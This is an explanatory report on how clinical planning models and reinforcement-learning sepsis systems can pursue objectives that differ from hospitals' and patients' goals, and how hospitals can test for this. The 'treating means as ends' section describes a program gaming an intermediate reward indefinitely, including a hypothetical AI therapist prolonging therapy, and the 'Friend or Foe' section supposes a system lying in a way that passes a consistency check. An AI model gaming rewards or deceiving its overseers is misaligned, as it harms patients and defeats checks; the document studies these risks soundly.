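On these figures, home care is better for both the patient and the provider, whether the patient lives or dies. The best policy would therefore be to offer it to everyone, whatever their predicted risk. Yet the researchers set a threshold of 25%, chosen for its classification accuracy. Either the weights leave out something that the clinicians care about, such as the danger of keeping a treatable patient out of hospital, or the threshold is far too high. Readers can see this inconsistency because the researchers published the weights.

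The display of the curves did less well, with mixed reviews from three clinicians who assessed the system using ten invented patients. A large language model explains each patient's curves, and one reviewer rated these explanations 2.1 out of 5 for accuracy because they speculated about quality of life and costs. No patients helped set the weights or review the system.

### Applying the weights after training

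Once a hospital has chosen its weights, it can build them into the model's training or apply them to the finished predictions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that building them into training can backfire, even though training can then focus on the errors that matter most.

Researchers trained models to recognise diseases on chest X-rays and gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other finding. They used this weight while training one set of models. They trained the other set without it, then adjusted the predictions with a formula. Over five runs, the average weighted error (lower is better) was 0.805 for the models trained with the weight and 0.749 for those adjusted afterwards.

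With only two possible diagnoses, weighting pneumonia 99 to 1 turns a 5% chance of pneumonia into a score of 84%, and a 50% chance into 99%. Learning to tell patients with these two risks apart therefore improves the model's training objective only slightly, although a doctor would want to know the difference.

The effect on decisions was smaller. Adjusting afterwards raised the value of the final classifications by about 6% for pneumonia and by 2% for a collapsed lung, but made no difference on average for two other findings. X-ray classification is also very different from discharge planning, and a ratio of 99 to 1 is extreme. The study doesn't show that training for decisions, the approach in Liu's tutorial, always fails.

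Applying the weights after prediction has practical advantages even where the two methods perform equally well. The hospital can change a weight without retraining the model, and it can use different weights for different patients. Reviewers can also check the predictions against actual outcomes before they debate how much each outcome should count.

### Rewards for a sequence of treatments

An intensive-care team changes treatment many times a day, unlike a discharge planner, who makes one recommendation. To plan a whole course of treatment, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The reward serves as the utility function. Most of the debate about reinforcement learning in medicine concerns sepsis, for which doctors must keep adjusting intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

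The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which a British and American team published in 2018. It chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The team trained and checked it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 from other hospitals. The reward depended only on survival, measured at 90 days in the training data. On a scale from −100 to 100, the team estimated the value of the system's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' treatment at 56.9. The system would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

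The estimates come from old records, in which doctors were not following the system's advice but sometimes happened to give similar doses. Patients whose doses matched the advice had the lowest mortality, but this may be because straightforward cases tend to receive typical doses and do well whatever the doctor does.

The same problem can distort what a system learns. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because sicker patients receive more of it and die more often. A policy can therefore reflect which patients received a drug as well as what the drug did, although this particular bias would not explain why the AI Clinician favoured more vasopressors.

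In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that systems trained with time divided into fixed steps also adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times, as they do on a real ward. Standard tests on old records don't reveal this weakness if those records use the same fixed steps.

Survival is a strong candidate for the reward because it matters in itself and doctors cannot improve it by changing how they record it. But if survival is the only reward, surviving with severe disability scores the same as recovering fully, and a patient who would have refused further treatment counts as a success if she lives.

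*medR* (2026) argues that a reward based only on survival is hard to learn from. The program gets one result after dozens of decisions, and a robust patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one may die despite the best care. The paper reports that this reward gave the worst results in both its sepsis and its ventilation tasks. It recommends rewarding improvements in the patient's physical condition and keeping survival as a separate check on whether the reward produces good policies. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 246 articles, reports that medical systems usually combine short-term rewards for better severity scores with a long-term reward for survival or recovery.

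*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) uses the short-term measures only to rule out treatments. The program removes those that look inferior however one weights survival against the other measures, then selects among the rest by survival alone. A misleading blood test can therefore wrongly rule out a treatment, but the program never selects a treatment for improving the test result. On real sepsis records, the method scored better than two standard alternatives and rarely ruled out treatments that doctors often chose, though the scores again come from past data.

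Researchers had still not agreed on a reward in 2026. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) proposes learning a reward from clinicians' notes and compares it with rewards based on death, organ failure and an early-warning score. It uses the same learning algorithm each time, so any difference in the recommended treatment comes from the reward. This helps anyone choosing an objective see how much the choice changes the recommended treatment.

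Evidence from patients is arriving slowly. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that the AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in British hospitals. Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study in which intensive-care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. The study has 64 participants, too few to show whether the system saves lives. It excludes patients who are not to receive full active treatment, which is a sensible hard limit for a system whose only objective is survival.

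A newer system recommends when to add vasopressin to the usual drug, norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that this system, from the OVISS study, recommended adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors typically waited until 0.37. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier research suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk ratio for death was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

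A randomised trial can test whether starting vasopressin early helps, without using the software. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes one such trial, VASSPR, which compares adding vasopressin at a dose of 0.1 with waiting until 0.4. If starting early doesn't help, the case for the system's advice will be much weaker. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that, for now, most of what these algorithms produce is best treated as a source of hypotheses.

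### Treating a means as an end

Rewarding an intermediate goal, such as normal blood pressure, gives a program more to learn from, but the program may then optimize that goal at the expense of the real one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can have this effect.

Their example has three states. The program spends most of its time in an ordinary state, worth 0 per step. With a small probability at each step, it can move to an intermediate state, which is worth −1 because getting there takes effort. From there it can go straight to the goal, which is worth a large amount, and then it returns to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for any number of steps.

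Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% per step. A program that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer scores the intermediate state at +1 instead of −1 to encourage progress. Always moving on then averages about 0.99 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 1, so the program stays there and never reaches the goal again. Under the true values, it averages −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

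The designer's mistake was to mix up a state's reward, meaning what it is worth in itself, with its value, which includes everything it may lead to. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as β in

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

In the numerical example, a β of about 2% is enough to change the program's behaviour. According to the theorem, for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the program will get stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough.

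The proof covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a less valuable step towards it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns a reward each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion. The therapist earns nothing more from a patient who is cured and leaves, so it earns the most by setting short exercises indefinitely.

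Intensive care has some of the same features. A sepsis planner that earns a reward every four hours for acceptable blood pressure could favour high doses of vasopressors, which raise the pressure whether or not the patient is recovering. It could also collect more reward from a longer stay. But every stay ends, doctors can intervene, and a large reward for survival would offset part of the effect, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a planner would fail.

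Designers can also reward changes in a patient's condition instead of the condition itself. If a fall in blood pressure takes away as much reward as the earlier rise added, the program gains nothing by going back and forth or by waiting. Marklund and colleagues cite a method from 1999 that uses this idea to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. One of the rewards in the comparison based on clinicians' notes combines the current level of organ failure with its recent change. The part based on the current level does not prevent the program from gaining reward in these ways.

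Learning the reward from people's choices can introduce the same confusion. People usually choose a step because of where they expect it to lead, but common learning methods treat the choice as evidence that people value the step itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people compare single steps, a standard method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. A clinician might send frail patients to a nursing facility only because she fears they will fall at home. A planner that learned its objective from her decisions could treat the facility as good in itself and keep recommending it to a patient whose family had already made the house safe.

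## Testing whether model and clinicians disagree about goals

A planner with the wrong objective can pass the tests that hospitals normally run before using a model. Those tests measure the model's calibration (whether its predicted risks match the observed rates) and its AUC (how well it ranks patients by risk) for an outcome such as readmission. Neither result depends on how bad patients or clinicians consider that outcome, so neither can show whether the planner gives it the right weight.

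Hospitals often cannot test the neglected outcomes because nobody recorded them. For example, a hospital may have no record of whether the daughter of the 82-year-old woman with heart failure gave up a job to look after her.

Two different objectives also lead to the same plan for most patients. For a man who walks unaided and lives with his wife, going home will probably give both the lowest risk of readmission and the most days at home. A patient who needs a nurse all night may have no realistic choice but a facility.

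### Finding the discharges where the plans differ

Suppose that minimising readmission and maximising days at home lead to different plans in 20 of every 1,000 discharges. A quality team reads 50 charts chosen at random. Each chart has a 98% chance of containing no conflict, so the chance that the whole sample contains none is about

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

The team has a further 37% chance of finding exactly one conflict, which it could easily attribute to an unusual patient. It would have to read about 150 charts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

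The hospital can find these cases with less work by running the planner twice on the same 1,000 discharges, once with each objective, and listing the 20 in which the recommended plan changes. The team reads all 20 and picks its other 30 charts at random from the remaining discharges, where it may notice a goal that neither objective includes. The team can also see how large the difference is in each case, since a switch that gains 20 days at home matters more than one that gains half a day.

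This method needs a prediction of the second outcome under each plan, and errors in those predictions will create some false conflicts and hide some real ones. For a goal with no past data, such as sparing the daughter's job, staff would have to ask the family or make a rough estimate. The list also can't be used to decide which objective is right. Checking whether the planner or the clinicians did better in the past doesn't resolve this either, because the answer depends on which outcome the hospital uses to score them.

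### Omitted payoff bias in the bail study

The term "omitted payoff bias" comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. Judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict that risk. In a simulation, detaining defendants starting with those at highest predicted risk could either cut failures to appear by about 25% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear.

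The judges also seemed to rank defendants differently from the model. They received cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If they all ranked defendants by risk, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jailed, plus the next riskiest. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

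This pattern could mean that judges misjudged risk or that they were pursuing a different goal, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested several alternatives. Judges might have cared more about preventing violence than missed court dates, but releasing defendants according to the model's ranking also reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13% in the simulation. Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities, but the gain barely shrank when the researchers stopped the model from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

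Judges might also have spared people with jobs or families, which the data did not record. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave a randomly chosen half of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges already meeting their own goals would have ignored the guidelines. This is the weakest of their checks, because a judge may follow an official guideline to avoid blame, whatever her own goals.

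The researchers chose bail because the law gives it a narrow goal. They contrast it with sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending would not show that a model could choose better sentences. Discharge planning is much more like sentencing, because it has several legitimate goals, and hospitals measure few of them.

### A test that allows for unknown goals

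Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for researchers who don't know what a decision maker wants. They check whether any preferences, within broad limits, would explain her choices if her predictions were accurate. If none would, Rambachan concludes that she is making systematic prediction mistakes.

The test starts from a risk threshold. A judge weighs the harm of jailing someone who would have appeared against the harm of releasing someone who won't, and this sets the risk above which she detains people. Her estimate of the risk can draw on things that nobody recorded, such as the defendant's manner in court. If her predictions are accurate, the people she releases from any group must fail to appear at a rate no higher than her threshold, and the people she detains must have a rate no lower than it. For groups to which she applies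 the same threshold,

highest rate among those released ≤ threshold ≤ lowest rate among those detained.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have often missed court, and 40% of them fail to appear. She also detains some defendants with clean records, at most 25% of whom would have failed to appear. No single risk threshold for detention fits both decisions, because it would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%. However she weighs missed court dates against unnecessary detention, she would do better to detain more of the first group and release more of the second.

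If the first figure were 20% instead of 40%, any threshold between 20% and 25% would explain her choices, and the test would find no mistake. That range is also evidence about her goals, because a planner that detained people above a 10% risk of the same outcome would weigh the two errors differently from her.

Rambachan proves that almost any choices can pass the test unless the researcher makes two assumptions. One is that the judge applies the same threshold to the groups being compared. If she is more willing to take chances with people who have missed court before, a threshold of 45% for them and 20% for the others would explain all her choices. The researcher must therefore name some recorded facts that affect the judge's predictions but not how much she minds each error.

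The other assumption limits how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, which nobody observed. Without a limit, all of them might have failed to appear, and the judge might have had perfect private information. Random assignment of cases can supply the limit because it gives judges similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 8 of them fail to appear. If the 5 she detains would all have failed to appear too, the total would be 13, so that is the maximum. A stricter judge releases 60 of every 100 similar defendants, and 3 of them fail to appear. At most 10 of the 40 she detains would therefore have failed to appear, which gives the 25% in the example.

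Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, even if their thresholds could vary with the defendant's race and age, and at least 32% did if thresholds could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. These judges reacted too little to the difference between very high and very low risks. In simulations, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases did at least as well as the judges, but letting it decide every case did worse under some ways of weighing failures to appear against detention.

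A judge can also fail the test because the researcher misunderstood her goals. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which the data do not include. If married defendants were more likely to miss court and judges were also more reluctant to jail them, a judge who predicts accurately could fail. A judge who predicts poorly may also pass if some unusual set of preferences happens to fit her mistakes.

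In medicine, the test suits an emergency doctor deciding which patients to investigate for a heart attack. Hospitals learn whether a patient had a heart attack only if the doctor investigates, much as courts learn how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge releases them. A staff rota may assign patients to doctors almost at random. Researchers also commonly assume that a doctor considers a missed heart attack equally bad in every patient.

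The choice between home and a nursing facility is much harder to test. The destination changes the risk of readmission, so researchers would need Rambachan's more general version of the test, which covers choices between treatments. They would also need a fact about the patient that affects the clinician's predictions but not her goals. A blood sodium level might qualify, but age, frailty and family support probably would not, because they also affect what a patient wants from the weeks after hospital.

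Sample size is another obstacle. Each of the 25 judges heard at least 5,000 cases, and a doctor who discharges 500 patients a year would need ten years to make as many decisions. A hospital could combine the decisions of several doctors, but only by assuming that they have the same goals.

### Asking clinicians for their predictions

A hospital can separate facts from goals more directly by asking clinicians what they expect to happen. In *Man vs. Machine*, Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) asked 106 clinicians, nearly all doctors, at a public hospital in Dallas to rate the readmission risk of patients about to leave. They compared the ratings for 1,183 hospital stays with the predictions of a model based on electronic records.

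The clinicians and the model each had an AUC of 0.66, but they agreed in only 56.7% of cases, when chance alone would have produced agreement in about 48%. Among patients who returned, the model rated 75% as high risk and the clinicians rated 44% as high risk. Among patients who did not return, the model rated 49% as low risk and the clinicians rated 79% as low risk.

Combining the two predictions raised the AUC to 0.70, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked. When clinicians named a social problem, mental illness or substance abuse as the most likely reason for a return, the model's predictions were slightly better than theirs. The researchers had expected clinicians to do better because clinicians know more about patients' social circumstances.

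*Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (Miller, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) compared clinicians' predictions with the LACE score for 359 patients at an academic hospital. Senior doctors had an AUC of 0.69 and LACE had 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. The study excluded patients who died within 30 days, went into hospice care or had asked not to return to hospital. These exclusions make sense when comparing predictions, but they remove many of the patients for whom avoiding readmission is least likely to be the main goal.

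If a planner's model and the clinicians disagree about risk as often as they did in Dallas, clinicians will reject many recommendations even if the goals are the same. To find out how many, a hospital would have to ask clinicians to estimate a patient's risk under each possible plan, because the choice of plan depends on the difference between those risks. Neither study asked for these estimates.

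For the woman with heart failure, the planner estimates the risk at 22% at home and 16% in the facility. Suppose the clinician puts the risks at 14% and 15% because she knows that the patient's daughter is a nurse. If staff enter her estimates and the planner then recommends home with its objective unchanged, her different estimates are enough to explain the disagreement. If she accepts 22% and 16% and still chooses home, the disagreement must come from her goals or from a practical obstacle such as coverage. If she puts the risks at 18% and 16%, the planner still recommends the facility, so her different estimates alone don't explain the disagreement.

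Clinicians should write down their estimates before they see the planner's advice or choose a plan. Otherwise they may adjust the numbers to fit a choice they have already made.

### Good accuracy after a harmful change

A steady or rising AUC after a hospital starts using a model may not be reassuring, although some hospitals treat it that way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre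 withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, for whom radiotherapy makes no difference to survival, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, for whom it raises six-month survival from 30% to 50%. Before adopting the model, the centre treats everyone. Afterwards, it treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours.

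| | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 120 | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths, yet the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-growing group instead, nobody would have died as a result and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. The centre wanted to treat the patients who would benefit, but mistakenly chose them by predicted survival.

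The model predicted 50% survival for the fast-growing group and only 30% survived, so a calibration check would detect a change. But the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model would correctly predict 30%, and the centre would keep withholding the treatment that could have raised survival.

Even perfect calibration does not show that a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on its predictions has not changed patients' outcomes. The predictions can stay right under the new treatment only if patients do no better than before. A useful model can also become less accurate, because treatment saves some of the patients it predicted would die.

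The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. They show that a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes under the old and new policies, which an accuracy score cannot do. How often hospitals cause this kind of harm is outside the scope of the proofs.

### Expert preference and agreement with past data

Another approach is to ask experts which recommendations they prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained language models on more than 8,000 treatment records from a Chinese hospital. One model learned to imitate the records. The researchers then trained a copy of it further, rewarding correct answers, and this second model scored higher on the automatic tests. It picked the recorded treatment strategy 76.5% of the time,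 compared with 73.8% for the first.

Physicians then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They chose the first model's answer as the best in 51.2% of comparisons, the higher-scoring model's in 26.2%, and the original doctors' plans in 22.7%. They also rated the first model higher for its reasoning and the feasibility of its plans, but only by about a tenth of a point.

Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, but it is less surprising than it sounds. The two models' average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. The automatic tests also gave higher scores for agreement with the original doctors' plans, which the reviewers liked least, so there is no obvious reason to expect reviewers to prefer a model that reproduces those plans more closely.

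The experiment is good evidence that experts can prefer a model that scores lower on a test. It gives little evidence about which model is better for patients, because the researchers did not compare how many patients would have had a baby under each plan. The reviewers also found invented content more often in the model they preferred (18.6% against 15.0%), so they may have preferred it for its clear explanations despite its errors.

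Training on past decisions raises a related problem. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that a program built to replace a radiologist predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers want the judgements radiologists would reach on reflection. Similarly, a planner that matches what busy clinicians did last year may not match what they would choose with more time.

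An AI system could match past outcomes perfectly without sharing a hospital's aims. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) show this in *Friend or Foe* with the example of a treatment that helps 40% of patients. The hospital knows that figure but not which patients benefit. It gives the system a new fact about each patient that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the need for treatment differs between the groups.

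Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group, which makes up 60% of patients, does. A system whose objective is to do harm could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Since 60% × 2/3 = 40%, the report would match the overall share of patients that the hospital knows need treatment. The hospital would then treat everyone in the larger group, because most of them appear to need it, and nobody who actually needs treatment would get it.

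Fudenberg and Liang assume a system that knows the truth and may lie about it. This describes a readmission model poorly, but even without deception, a model could make the same error and pass the same check. They suggest limiting how many patients the system's advice can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the new fact singles out 1% of them, bad advice can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. A hospital could get similar protection by starting with a small pilot, and following up the patients would soon expose the false report in the example.

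### An order for the tests

A hospital can begin with its old records and move on to more expensive tests only if it finds conflicts that matter.

1. Run the planner on past discharges with its own objective and with at least one alternative, then list the patients whose plan changes. This shows how often the written objectives conflict and how much is at stake. It cannot reveal a goal that nobody wrote down.

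2. Check the predictions for patients like those on the list, using several months of discharges if there are few of them. Good average accuracy can hide large errors in a group this small. The check can show whether the predictions were right for the plan each patient followed, but not what would have happened under the other plan.

3. For new patients whose plans conflict, ask clinicians to estimate each outcome under each plan before they see the advice, then to choose a plan and give a reason. Rerun the planner with their estimates. This shows how many disagreements the facts alone could explain. It doesn't show whether the remaining ones reflect the patient's wishes or the clinician's habits.

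4. Ask the same patients which plan they would choose, giving them the estimates for both. Their answers show whose goals the planner is missing, although some patients will be too ill or confused to answer, and the wording may influence others.

5. If clinicians make thousands of similar decisions and patients reach them almost at random, apply Rambachan's test. It can show that no preferences of the kind the researcher allows would explain a clinician's choices. It cannot show that her preferences are good ones, and most discharge teams will not have enough data to use it.

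6. Randomly assign patients or wards to the planner or to usual care, and measure readmissions, deaths, days at home and what patients report. This is the best evidence of what the planner does to the outcomes the hospital measures. If readmissions fall and patients also spend fewer days at home, the trial will show the size of both changes, but someone will still have to decide whether the exchange is worth making.

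## Using clinicians' overrides as evidence

Once a hospital starts using a planner, its records show how often clinicians override the planner's recommendations by rejecting or changing them. Overrides take little effort to collect, and they come from people who have met the patient. But an override alone does not show whether the clinician and the planner had different goals, information or estimates of the risk.

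### Why a raw override rate reveals little

Most published override rates concern medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them.

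The same review suggests that this may not be the whole explanation. Experts who checked the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For warnings about drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are ignoring good warnings or that the software is producing bad ones.

An alert can also change treatment even when doctors override it most of the time. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. But in the randomised trial of the alert, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Blood pressure also improved more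 in the alert group. The most common reason for an override was that the doctor planned to measure the blood pressure again. Doctors probably often overrode the alert to delay the decision, then ordered the treatment in the usual way.

The doctors' comments show that a single rate combines overrides made for different reasons. One wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had caused dangerous swelling. Another wrote "Not PCP", because someone else was the patient's primary care doctor. A third noted that the patient was elderly and "within range of SBP <160", a looser blood pressure target than the alert's limit of 140. Only the third comment suggests that the doctor was pursuing a different goal.

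### Five types of override

Singh, Gupta and colleagues argue in *Learning from Disagreement* (April 2026) that hospitals should treat overrides as information about what clinicians prefer, much as chatbot developers use people's ratings. They divide overrides into five types, each of which should change a different part of the system. Their main example is a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%.

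| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has stopped taking her tablets, and the record does not show it | The patient information the system uses |
| Clinical judgement | The clinician has the same information but reaches a different conclusion | The value the system gives to each treatment |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing, and the system should not learn from this override |
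| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug and refers the patient to a specialist | The system's estimate of the clinician's skill, and the support it offers |

Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so the system has to infer the type from the plan the clinician chose instead, her past overrides, what her colleagues do and any reason she gives.

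The system then learns how much each treatment is worth from the choices clinicians make. The main formula is

chance of choosing the alternative = σ(β × (value of alternative − value of recommendation)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and it gives 50% when the two values are equal. The values depend on the patient's condition and on the organisation's rules and payment contract. The number β measures how reliably a clinician picks the better option:

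β = β₀ + β₁ × capability,

where capability runs from 0 to 1 and both constants are positive. As an invented example, let β₀ be 1, β₁ be 4 and the alternative be better by 0.5. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 would then choose it 91% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.2 would choose it 71% of the time. During training, the software looks for the values that best fit the recorded choices, and it gives more weight to the choices of capable clinicians.

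The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops making sound recommendations because many clinicians lack the skill or confidence to follow them. In their illustration, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the advice to start the drug because they doubt their own skill. A system that counts every clinician equally treats the advice as bad and stops giving it. If each of the other 15 clinicians counted three times as much, they would outweigh the 35 by 45 to 35, and the system would keep making the recommendation.

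The formula does not fit this illustration well. Because β is always positive, it predicts that even the least capable clinician will choose the better treatment more than half the time, but most of the less capable clinicians in the illustration choose the worse one. The formula models a lack of skill as random error, but a clinician who is nervous about an unfamiliar drug will avoid it consistently.

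The extra weight can still correct the result if the system correctly identifies the capable clinicians. It estimates capability partly from how well its own values predict each clinician's choices. If those values wrongly favour referral, the 35 clinicians who refer will look capable and the other 15 will not. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose starting with estimates based on clinicians' training and experience, and rejecting any model whose preferred treatments are associated with worse patient outcomes. The outcome check works best for deaths and hospital stays, because records often omit loss of function and quality of life.

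The main gap for objective mismatch is that none of the five types separates a dispute about goals from a dispute about facts. An override counts as clinical judgement whether the clinician doubts the planner's estimates or accepts them but puts more value on the patient's time at home. The system may also wrongly rate a clinician with an unusual goal as less capable, because it treats disagreement with capable colleagues as a sign of low capability.

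The authors work for Altitude, a company that developed the framework while running a system of this kind. They had not yet validated the framework's predictions when they published it. The figure of 35 in 50 is an illustration rather than a finding.

### Sepsis advice and what acceptance means

An experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues suggests that a clinician's acceptance of a recommendation is weak evidence that the clinician shares the system's goal. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026) describes how they asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and vasopressors for four to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. The AI system ranked treatments by estimated risk of death in hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment,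 a few options to consider or a few options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. Five experts had already rated the treatments, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

Physicians chose the system's recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation and in 8.0% when they did not. Assuming that the advice did not put off anyone who would have chosen the treatment anyway, about 70% of the acceptances were due to it. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

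Reading a recommendation is unlikely to have changed the physicians' goals. Some may have taken it as new evidence about survival, and others may have deferred to it because the case was hard. In either case, their agreement doesn't show that they would make survival the only objective.

The advice was often poor because the researchers had chosen complex cases, in which the system was less reliable. Always following the single recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw options to avoid made an optimal choice 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a recommendation.

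When physicians departed from a poor recommendation, their choice was far more likely to be optimal if it was a neighbouring treatment than if it was further away. They might, for example, accept the advice on fluids but change the vasopressor. A record that allowed only "accepted" or "rejected" would list every departure as a rejection. It would show an override rate of 73% for the single recommendation but would not capture how the recommendation influenced what physicians did instead. The experiment used written cases and expert ratings, so it does not show what would happen to patients.

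An earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), shows more of the reasoning behind such choices. In it, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients, three of them with advice from a version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases where its advice differed from common practice. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two relied on at least part of it every time. Three considered each recommendation and either followed it completely or rejected it. The other twelve negotiated, taking some parts of the advice while changing or delaying others.

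One clinician agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids for a couple of hours first, which a simple record would show as a rejection. Another felt "ambivalent" about a patient and went along with the advice, which would appear as an acceptance. Overall, the clinicians' choices matched the advice 42% of the time, but the figure was 33% even when they had not seen it.

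The way an AI system's answer is presented can also affect whether clinicians accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible.

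Training clinicians to use AI does not reliably stop them from deferring to it. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from ChatGPT scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), overreliance on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital might therefore get clinicians to accept the planner's recommendations more often by redesigning the screen, without bringing the planner's objective any closer to what patients want.

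### Learning the objective from overrides

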